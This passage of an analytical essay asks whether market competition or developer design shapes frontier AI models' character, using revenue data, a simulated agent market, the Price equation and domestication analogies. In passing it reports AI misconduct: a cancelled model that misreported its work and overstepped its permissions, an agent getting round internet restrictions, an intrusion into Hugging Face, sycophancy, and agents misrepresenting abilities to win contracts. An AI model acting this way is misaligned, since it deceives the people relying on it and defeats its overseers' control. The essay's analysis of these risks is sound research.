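A variant with a large advantage, such as growing twice as fast as its rivals, takes over about half the time even in a population of five. In a large population, it would go from 20 to 99.6 percent in ten generations. The small-numbers objection therefore holds only if selfish traits give their lineages a modest advantage. Whether they do depends on the market, so we can't tell from population genetics.

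Luck is not a safeguard either. In Moran's model, if four of five lineages are careful and the fifth gains a 10 percent advantage by being careless, the careless one has a 24 percent chance of taking over. Without the advantage, its chance would still be 20 percent.

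## Is market selection among today's frontier models strong or weak?

Selection between the two largest frontier companies has been strong in 2026. Anthropic's revenue has grown about 30 percent faster than OpenAI's per generation of models, which is three times the advantage in the bakery examples. But this is a difference between companies, and it shows almost nothing about whether customers favour a particular trait in the models. That would be hard to find out with so few companies.

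### Estimating the advantage from revenue

Revenue is a reasonable first measure of a lineage's success because it helps pay for the next model. AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company statement carried by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put it at over $65 billion by July 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion at the end of 2025, and The Business Times reported in August that it had risen to over $40 billion.

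Anthropic's revenue was 45 cents for every dollar of OpenAI's at the start of the year (9/20) and about $1.63 by the summer (65/40). This ratio is the odds between the two companies, and it rose by a factor of 3.6.

If one company has a constant advantage s, the odds multiply by 1 + s in each generation. Each company released four new top models in the period, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 at Anthropic and from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.6 at OpenAI. The odds grew by a factor of 3.6 over these four generations, so 1 + s is the fourth root of 3.6, or about 1.38. The estimate of s is therefore 38 percent per generation.

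The estimate depends on what counts as a generation. If we leave out Fable 5, which hardly replaced Opus 4.8, there are three generations instead of four, and s would be 53 percent. Anthropic's whole version number changed only once in those months and OpenAI's did not change, so a rate per base model would mean very little.

With five lineages and a selective advantage s of 0.38, N times s is about 1.9, so neither chance nor selection clearly dominates. In Moran's model, a single lineage with this advantage takes over a population of five 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a lineage with no advantage.

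### Do better figures change the estimate?

Most of these figures are unaudited, and several come from unnamed sources. "Over $40 billion" and "over $65 billion" are also lower bounds for slightly different dates. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave $50 billion. Anthropic's figure at the end of September was about $71 billion. If OpenAI's figure is $50 billion, s is 26 percent, whereas $70 billion would have made the companies almost level and s 18 percent.

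Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI includes only its own share of sales made through partners such as Microsoft, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Investors tried to convert one measure into the other but concluded that they lacked the information to do so.

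A constant difference in accounting would not matter here, because it would change the starting and final odds by the same proportion. But the share of Anthropic's revenue brought in by cloud companies grew from 11 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The fees Anthropic paid its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to about a sixth of its revenue in those six months. Subtracting a sixth from the July figure, and nothing from the 2025 figure, lowers s only from 38 to 32 percent.

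Annualised revenue is volatile. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, so a single good month can raise the figure a lot. Booked revenue, the money a company earned in a period, is steadier.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue per dollar of OpenAI's |
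|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | $4.59 billion | about $13 billion | about $0.35 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $5.7 billion | $0.83 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $6.7 billion | $1.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | $1.7 |

Anthropic's revenue figures come from its filings for a stock-market listing, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its first-quarter figure is the half-year total of $16.29 billion minus the second-quarter figure. OpenAI has made no such filing. Its 2025 total is calculated from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), which gives the ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's as nearly three to one. OpenAI's first-quarter figure comes from the newsletter Augment Pulse, which cites The Information.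 Its third-quarter figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its second-quarter figure is calculated from the growth rate in that article.

From the first quarter to the third, the odds doubled while each company released three new top models, which gives an s of 27 percent. The latest figures give a similar s, 29 percent. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion on 31 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, while OpenAI's was about $50 billion. The odds had risen by a factor of 3.6 since the end of 2025, and each company had released five new top models in that time.

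### An uneven advantage

The pace of change varied widely around its average of about 30 percent per generation. In August 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $5 billion and OpenAI's was $13 billion, according to Inc. Russia (2025). By the end of that year the odds had changed by a factor of only 1.2. They then doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 and stayed level in the third. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

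The advantage reversed between the summer and the end of September, when OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by about 25 percent and Anthropic's by about 9 percent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes a surge in OpenAI's sales after it launched GPT-6 in September. In October OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat, while Anthropic's rose by another 14 percent.

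That looks more like one large shift in the spring followed by smaller swings than like steady pressure. If so, it would be a mistake to project the rate of 30 percent per generation forward.

Still, Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from 31 to 62 percent. That shift is too large to be random variation among customers, so many of them must have had some reason in common. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. If 11,900 customers of equal size chose between two suppliers independently, chance would typically move a supplier's share by about half a percentage point. Even with 250 customers, roughly the number that paid Anthropic $10 million or more, chance would move it by only about 3 points.

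### Revenue, users and a growing market

The winner changes if success is measured by users instead of revenue. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. An Emarketer analyst in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* considers Claude uncompetitive among consumers, despite its solid base of business users. A trait of GPT models could therefore reach far more people than any trait of Claude, even if OpenAI's share of revenue is falling.

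The shift towards Anthropic also appears in business usage. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32 percent of enterprise use in 2025, Google 20 percent, and OpenAI 25 percent, down from 50 percent in 2023. The article doesn't name the survey behind these numbers. By these numbers, OpenAI's odds against all other providers combined fell from 1:1 to 1:3.

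However, a company can lose share and still grow. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Anthropic's growth also came largely from customers it already had. Their spending rose about ninefold over the year while total revenue rose about thirteenfold, so if both figures cover the same period, existing customers account for roughly two-thirds of current revenue. Some of them may have moved spending from OpenAI, but many were using AI more. In a market growing this way, selection changes the proportions of the lineages without removing any of them.

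### An experiment in which the market selects one trait

It is easier to find out how a market affects a trait when the competitors are otherwise identical. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created such a market with 20 AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question.

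In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A new agent then took its place. Sonnet wrote the new agent's prompt, following a general instruction to vary the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents received no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not adopt a strategy for the market.

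Pilgrim and colleagues ran this market ten times under each of three sets of rules. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost one unit. The neutral condition shows what copying and rewriting prompts do without selection. It had no money, and in every round two random agents left and the prompts for their replacements came from random members of the population.

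| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages surviving, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37 to 94 percent | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47 percent |
| Token | 37 to 10 percent | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93 percent |
| Neutral | 38 to 67 percent | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32 percent |

Accuracy collapsed in the token condition, even though nothing in the rules rewarded wrong answers. Models solve such problems better when they write out the steps, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Agents that skipped the steps used fewer tokens and survived. By the final rounds, the prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

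The rise in accuracy is less clear evidence of selection, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy condition. The neutral change was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that Sonnet tends to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. The result in the token condition is more convincing because selection would have had to overcome any such tendency.

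The number of surviving lineages also distinguishes selection from chance. In the neutral condition, chance alone eliminated 13 of the 20 founding lineages over 48 replacements per run. The token condition had about 49 replacements per run, but every final agent descended from a single founder in eight of its ten runs, compared with none of the neutral runs.

### Why 20 agents were enough

Selection was far stronger in this experiment than in the market for frontier models. In the token condition, an agent that wrote 400 tokens per answer lost 300 units a round and went bankrupt in the fourth round. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens made a profit every time and could keep producing copies. The advantage, s, is so large that N times s is well above 1 even when N is only 20 agents.

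The variation was large too. A single added line telling the agent to show no working could change its behaviour completely, so selection did not have to build up the result from many small steps. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran each condition ten times, so they could distinguish a repeatable outcome from an accident. The same comparison isn't possible for frontier models, because there is only one real market and it can't be rerun.

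Companies can also keep operating while they lose money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, but it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If the operating loss roughly matches the cash it spends, that would last about three years, long enough to release almost 20 new top models at its recent pace. Investors can keep an unprofitable lineage going for many generations, whereas an unprofitable agent in the experiment had only a few rounds.

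Pilgrim and colleagues compare their selection mechanism to businesses that try different prompts, drop the ones that perform badly and copy the ones that work. This comparison fits better than one with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a business can change its prompt while keeping the same model. A business would also probably notice if nine out of ten answers were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone checks the work, but point out that in some fields nobody does.

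### Customers buy a bundle

A business that chooses Claude gets its coding ability, price, availability on a particular cloud platform and character together. CNA attributes Anthropic's rise largely to its early focus on coding. Distribution also helped, as Claude was the only frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms in April 2026. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to new models, price cuts and AI agents. None of these explanations involves honesty, obedience or willingness to be switched off.

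A trait can still spread because the models that have it succeed for other reasons, just as a harmful gene can spread when it sits next to a beneficial one. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Suppose every Claude model has some habit that no GPT model has. Weighted by the two companies' revenue, the habit's share would have risen from 31 to 62 percent in ten months, whatever customers thought of it. If customers disliked the habit enough to slow Anthropic's growth by 5 percent per generation, Claude's other qualities would have needed to provide an advantage of 36 percent instead of 29 for the habit to spread as far.

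How long a trait can keep hitchhiking depends on why it comes with the winning ability. Some traits come with an ability only because the same company happened to develop both. Claude's coding skill and its manner of refusing requests are an example, and the distillation cases suggest that a rival can copy the first without the second. Other traits share a cause with the ability inside the model, as accuracy and token use did in the experiment, so a rival that copies the ability will probably get the trait too. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues, in which training models to write insecure code also made them behave badly in unrelated conversations. Traits of this second type are more worrying, because copying between companies would spread them instead of separating them from the ability.

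### How strong would the evidence have to be?

Suppose a researcher scores the best model of each of five companies for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and compares the scores with the companies' growth. By convention, a correlation is significant if unrelated quantities would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. For n companies, the threshold is

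r = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t comes from a standard statistical table and is 3.18 for five companies. The correlation must therefore exceed 0.88.

| Lineages compared | Correlation needed for significance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.88 means the trait alone would account for 77 percent of the variation in growth, which is very unlikely for any character trait when price, distribution and coding skill also matter. If the true correlation were 0.5, a substantial effect, a comparison of five companies would have about a one in eight chance of detecting it.

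A researcher who tests 20 traits that are unrelated to growth and to each other has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation by chance. Adding more model generations helps less than it seems to, because an advantage such as Anthropic's cloud partnerships carries over from one model to the next. Even five comparable growth figures are hard to obtain, because Google and Meta sell much of their AI as part of other products.

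These limits apply equally to the claim that the market favours selfish models and the claim that it favours well-behaved ones. Finding no significant correlation among five companies would not show that the market isn't selecting on a trait.

Comparing versions within one company avoids part of the problem. If a company randomly gives half its users a more flattering version of the same model, price, brand and distribution are the same for both groups, and each user is a separate observation.

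### Do users reward or punish particular traits?

Tests with users provide some of the best evidence on sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew it within days after public complaints. OpenAI said that users who tried the update in earlier tests seemed to like it. People may enjoy flattery in a single conversation but object when they notice that a model flatters them all the time. Either reaction matters for selection only if it changes which models people use or pay for, and outsiders have no figures on that.

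Laboratory results suggest that rewarding models for winning approval can encourage worse behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who linked training for human approval to sycophancy at the expense of accuracy, and El and Zou (2025), who found more harmful behaviour in models fine-tuned to win over audiences in a competitive setting. In an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents that bid for contracts and repeatedly rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. These experiments don't measure how many real customers would leave a supplier whose models behaved that way.

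The clearest case of a buyer punishing a restriction involves the US government. *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic "a supply-chain risk" after its leaders pressed for limits on the use of its technology for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The decision cut off sales to the government and to some other firms. A court later ruled it unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $19 billion in early March to over $30 billion in April. We can't tell from total revenue whether other customers admired Anthropic's position, ignored it or bought Claude in spite of it. The dispute was also more about the company's terms of use than about anything built into Claude.

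Customers' reactions to individual models are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, which The Wall Street Journal's sources blame largely on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI launched that model on 17 November, so its debut can't explain the first six weeks. Gupta adds in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI mistakenly undercharged most subscribers for using the new models, which reduced their need to buy extra credits.

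Serious misbehaviour has not visibly driven customers away either. OpenAI dates its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026, and its revenue grew by nearly 50 percent that quarter. Growth might have been faster without the incident, and customers on long contracts could not have left immediately. But any customer backlash had a smaller effect than new models and lower prices.

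## How much of a new model's character does its developer choose?

Developers choose much more of a new model's character than customers do, although training also produces changes that nobody wanted. The average model changes when customers move from one lineage to another or when a developer replaces a model with a different one. An equation from evolutionary biology measures how much each contributes.

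### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who turned to population genetics, published the equation in 1970:

change in the average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Here z is a lineage's score on some trait, Δz is its successor's score minus its own, w is the factor by which the lineage grows, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when high-scoring lineages grow faster. E is an average over the lineages, weighted by their starting shares. Biologists call the covariance part the selection term and the rest the transmission term.

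Suppose two lineages each have half the market and score 10 and 20 for sycophancy, so the average is 15. Their successors score 6 and 14, and customers move to the less sycophantic lineage until it has 60 percent of the market. The average falls by 5.8 points, to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.2.

If neither model had changed, the shift in market share would have lowered the average from 15 to 14 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20), so the selection term is −1.0. Redesign lowered the two models' scores by 4 and 6 points, an average of 4.8 when weighted by the new shares (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6). Redesign therefore accounts for 83 percent of the 5.8-point fall, although someone who saw only the average might attribute all of it to customers' choices.

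The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever caused the numbers. If a lineage loses customers because of a lawsuit, the loss counts toward the selection term even though it is drift. The transmission term includes every change between versions, whether the developer wanted it, felt forced to make it because a rival was ahead, or introduced it through a training error. A large transmission term therefore shows that customers' switching mattered little, but not that developers got what they wanted.

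The selection term also can't exceed the shift in market share multiplied by the difference between the lineages. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less than 6 percent of the time in targeted tests, against 14.5 percent for an earlier GPT-4o. Suppose two lineages with equal market shares differ by those 8.5 points. If the better one had a 30 percent advantage, about as strong as Anthropic's over OpenAI in 2026, customers' choices would lower the average rate of sycophancy by 0.6 points in one generation. Redesigning the worse one to match the better one would lower it by more than 4 points.

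### From a written character to a trained one

OpenAI and Anthropic both write down the character they want their models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, published since May 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict and directs models not to flatter. Anthropic rewrote its equivalent, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. It gives high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, including by switching it off. The trait at the centre of Hendrycks's argument is therefore an explicit design target in at least one leading line of models.

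The document affects a model's behaviour only through training. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developer uses these judgements as the reward for further training. Each step can produce behaviour the developer didn't intend, and Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the document.

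In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The problem arose at the reward stage of training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its scores were good, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

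The ratings were a form of customer pressure, as Hendrycks would point out, but they affected the model through its training target. One update introduced the trait and a rollback removed it, and neither change required any lineage to gain or lose market share.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat faults of character as a reason to block a launch. The lower rate of sycophancy in GPT-5 suggests that this had some effect. Customers also had some influence. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT that August, many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days and made GPT-5 warmer. The protests delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by half a year, until February 2026.

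### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, finished more demanding jobs without help and gave up less readily, but it did worse on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. The article reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

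Jain said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A model that stays within its permissions may stop at the first obstacle, and training it to persist may lead it to overstep those permissions. OpenAI presumably wanted the persistence but also got the overstepping. Both belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

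OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September and gave no new date (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*). It had been releasing models at "breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and the cancellation hardly slowed it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between ten and eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, compared with OpenAI's average of about eight weeks between releases.

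The company had also said it hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the cancelled model's base. If GPT-6.2 Astra is one of them, OpenAI, unlike a dog breeder, was able to discard an unwanted character and keep most of the expensive network underneath.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra implies that, in its own judgment, the model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. According to Reporter.gr, major developers rarely abandon a release over safety, but outsiders don't know how many candidates companies reject without announcing it.

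### Are AI models domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich would describe developers' control over new models as domestication. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Language models are fully domesticated, because developers build each new model, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-4 with GPT-5.

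The results of breeding depend on what breeders want. Many dogs are meek because people killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, but people also bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could breed AIs to kill, so "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". They claim only that there is no reason to expect selfishness by default when someone with foresight sets the selection criteria.

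They don't think competition between developers changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

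The comparison with airlines works only if customers or regulators punish failures, and AI companies have so far faced little punishment, even after the Hugging Face intrusion. Boudry and Friederich mention two more differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers don't understand a neural network as well as they understand a reactor. They answer that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics, but their own example of what could go wrong, potato varieties that turned poisonous, makes that answer less reassuring.

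### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the domestication argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They fear the ecosystem scenario most, because selfish replication outside human control reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital organisms. But they also think the breeder scenario is less safe than it looks.

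Farmers bred cows for milk and dogs for their coats, which didn't affect people's ability to control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken people's control over AI, as a figure in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates. Any imperfect attempt at control also favours AI systems that escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

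Boudry first responded in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which Quillette published in May 2026. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. That is weak evidence about a model such as Claude, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board and so never had a way to escape control. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, and it supports both sides. It was more capable than its predecessor and harder to keep within bounds, as Müller and colleagues would predict, but OpenAI noticed and refused to release it, as Boudry would predict.

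Müller and colleagues also object that later users may select for traits the developer tried to remove, such as the ability to hold people's attention. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by people with different aims. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so blind evolution isn't needed to explain the harm. He adds that breeders with different tastes produce many kinds of dog, which makes convergence on one selfish type less likely. His reply seems right as an answer to Hendrycks, but the difference between evolution and deliberate design may not matter to the owner of a harmful model.

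In July, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, with a reply by Müller and colleagues. They argue that developers can test only how a complex AI behaves, not what produces the behaviour, and that such tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. Some arithmetic supports the second claim. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a company that tests it on 100,000 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the model performs a hundred million tasks a day after release, the failure would happen about a hundred times a day.

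In *What Does AI Want?*, a reply on his own site, Boudry notes that until recently breeders could judge animals only by their behaviour and appearance. That is true, but a breeder who misses a rare fault gets a few bad dogs, whereas a developer who misses one puts it into every copy of the model.

They also disagree about deception. In biology, a deceiver benefits from misleading others, which helps its genes spread. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing this way, so it shows only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot can profess love without feeling it. This argument is a good reason not to infer selfish drives from the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the distinction matters little to a user whom the model has wrongly told that a job is finished.

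Müller and colleagues and Boudry agree on more than their exchange suggests, and both would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is, and neither side offers a measurement. Rana and Singh (2026) criticize this lack of measurement in another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

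### What a few generations of breeding can do

The best-known experiment in deliberate selection began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after him, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Without training the foxes, staff tested how each pup reacted to people and bred only from the tamest, usually no more than 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females.

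By the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a new top category for fox pups that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. These "elite" pups made up 18 percent of the tenth generation and 35 percent of the twentieth. After forty years and 30 to 35 generations, they made up 70 to 80 percent.

A standard formula explains why so few generations were enough. In each generation, a trait's average changes by its heritability times the selection differential, which is how far the chosen parents are above average. Keeping the top 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females puts the parents about 1.7 standard deviations above average. Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to people. Average tameness would therefore rise by 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 3.6 after six generations if heritability and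 variation stay the same, which would make almost every pup tamer than the average founder.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founders of Belyaev's experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Belyaev therefore started with farmed rather than wild foxes, some of whose ancestors were already friendly. Lord and colleagues also found that spotted coats, which popular accounts present as a by-product of tameness, existed before the experiment. These findings weaken the claim that breeding for tameness brings a whole set of other traits with it. The evidence that behaviour changed rapidly largely stands, although the foxes started out tamer than the usual story implies.

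The foxes also show why a small population hampers the market much more than a breeder. In a market with five lineages, an accident unrelated to the trait can decide which one survives, whereas a breeder ranks the animals on the trait itself. Someone who bred only from the tamest of four foxes would choose, on average, an animal one standard deviation above the mean. With the same heritability, the next generation would be about a third of a standard deviation tamer, though chance would still make any single attempt uncertain.

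Developers have another advantage over Belyaev, because they can train a trait directly instead of waiting for it to appear. But like him, they can select only on what they test. Belyaev's staff could see whether a fox bit them, whereas OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released a sycophantic model in April 2025.

### Does competition leave developers a choice?

Hendrycks counters that competition limits how freely developers can choose a model's character. If careful models sell worse, careful companies must either become less careful or lose their place at the frontier.

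Hendrycks's best evidence came in February 2026 from Anthropic, a company founded on concern about safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic loosened a commitment because rivals might not keep to it, which is close to what Hendrycks predicted.

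Companies did pause later that year, while they were almost level with each other. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI treats that halt as separate from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI also urged the rest of the industry to slow down.

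These pauses show that companies can stop work despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies would hold back when doing so put them at a serious disadvantage. Each pause followed a specific failure, covered only part of the company's work, and ended or could end when the company decided. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that September, since a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents and Florida's attorney general was suing the company. By contrast, the pledge that Anthropic gave up would have applied before any accident and might have held the company back for months while rivals caught up.

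A developer's freedom to choose a trait depends on how much that trait slows the company's growth. If caution slows a company's growth relative to its only rival by 5 percent per generation, its market share falls from 50 to 37 percent over ten generations, which a well-funded company could survive. At 30 percent per generation, its share falls to 3 percent. Nobody has measured this effect for honesty or for staying within permissions. OpenAI's sales stalled in the month after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but one month of data is too little to tell whether the cancellation was the reason.

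Being careful would turn from a competitive disadvantage into an advantage if customers or courts punished companies for agents that overstep, as they punished airlines for crashes.

### Learning is faster than selection

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao calculate how much faster a population changes when its members can learn, comparing three mechanisms. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' shares of the population change. In Lamarckian evolution, a lineage also learns and passes on what it has learned. In agent-directed evolution, a lineage also tries out variants of itself, keeps the best and decides how many to try.

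Imagine birds that nest either in a valley or on a hill. In dry years only the valley nests succeed, and in wet years only the hill nests do. A lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first wet year. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run puts a fraction of its nests in the valley equal to the probability of a dry year. If that probability is p and a lineage uses the fraction f instead, its loss of growth per generation is

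p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Lo and Zhao then raise the probability of a dry year from 40 to 60 percent, while almost every lineage still puts 40 percent of its nests in the valley. The formula gives a loss of 0.081, so a lineage that already puts 60 percent there grows about 8 percent faster per generation. Only one bird in 10,000 belongs to such a lineage. The table shows how many generations the whole population needs, on average, to remove 99 percent of the loss.

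| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the lineages' shares change | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning also closes 10 percent of the remaining gap | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | A variant also closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The best of ten variants is kept | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow because the better lineage starts out so rare. At 8 percent per generation, it needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. Learning doesn't depend on a rare lineage spreading. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 generations. Because the loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, only about 1 percent of the original loss is left by then.

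By these figures, the dozen or so replacements that OpenAI and Anthropic have each made since March 2023 are enough for agent-directed change but far too few for selection. The figures assume that the better lineage starts as one in 10,000, which makes selection look slower than it would be among a handful of companies. If that lineage began with a fifth of the population, selection would need nearly 50 generations, still far more than any company has had.

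Lo and Zhao chose the learning rates for illustration, so the exact numbers matter less than the ranking. But the ranking also depends on the learning rate. In this example, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 percent of the gap per generation.

### What if the developer aims at the wrong target?

In the table's fast mechanisms, every change is assumed to go in the right direction. Lo and Zhao drop that assumption in the part of their theory most relevant to character. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that the best fraction is 50 percent instead of 60. The learning lineage then approaches 50 percent, improving as quickly as before by the evaluator's measure, and trying more variants only gets it to that wrong answer sooner.

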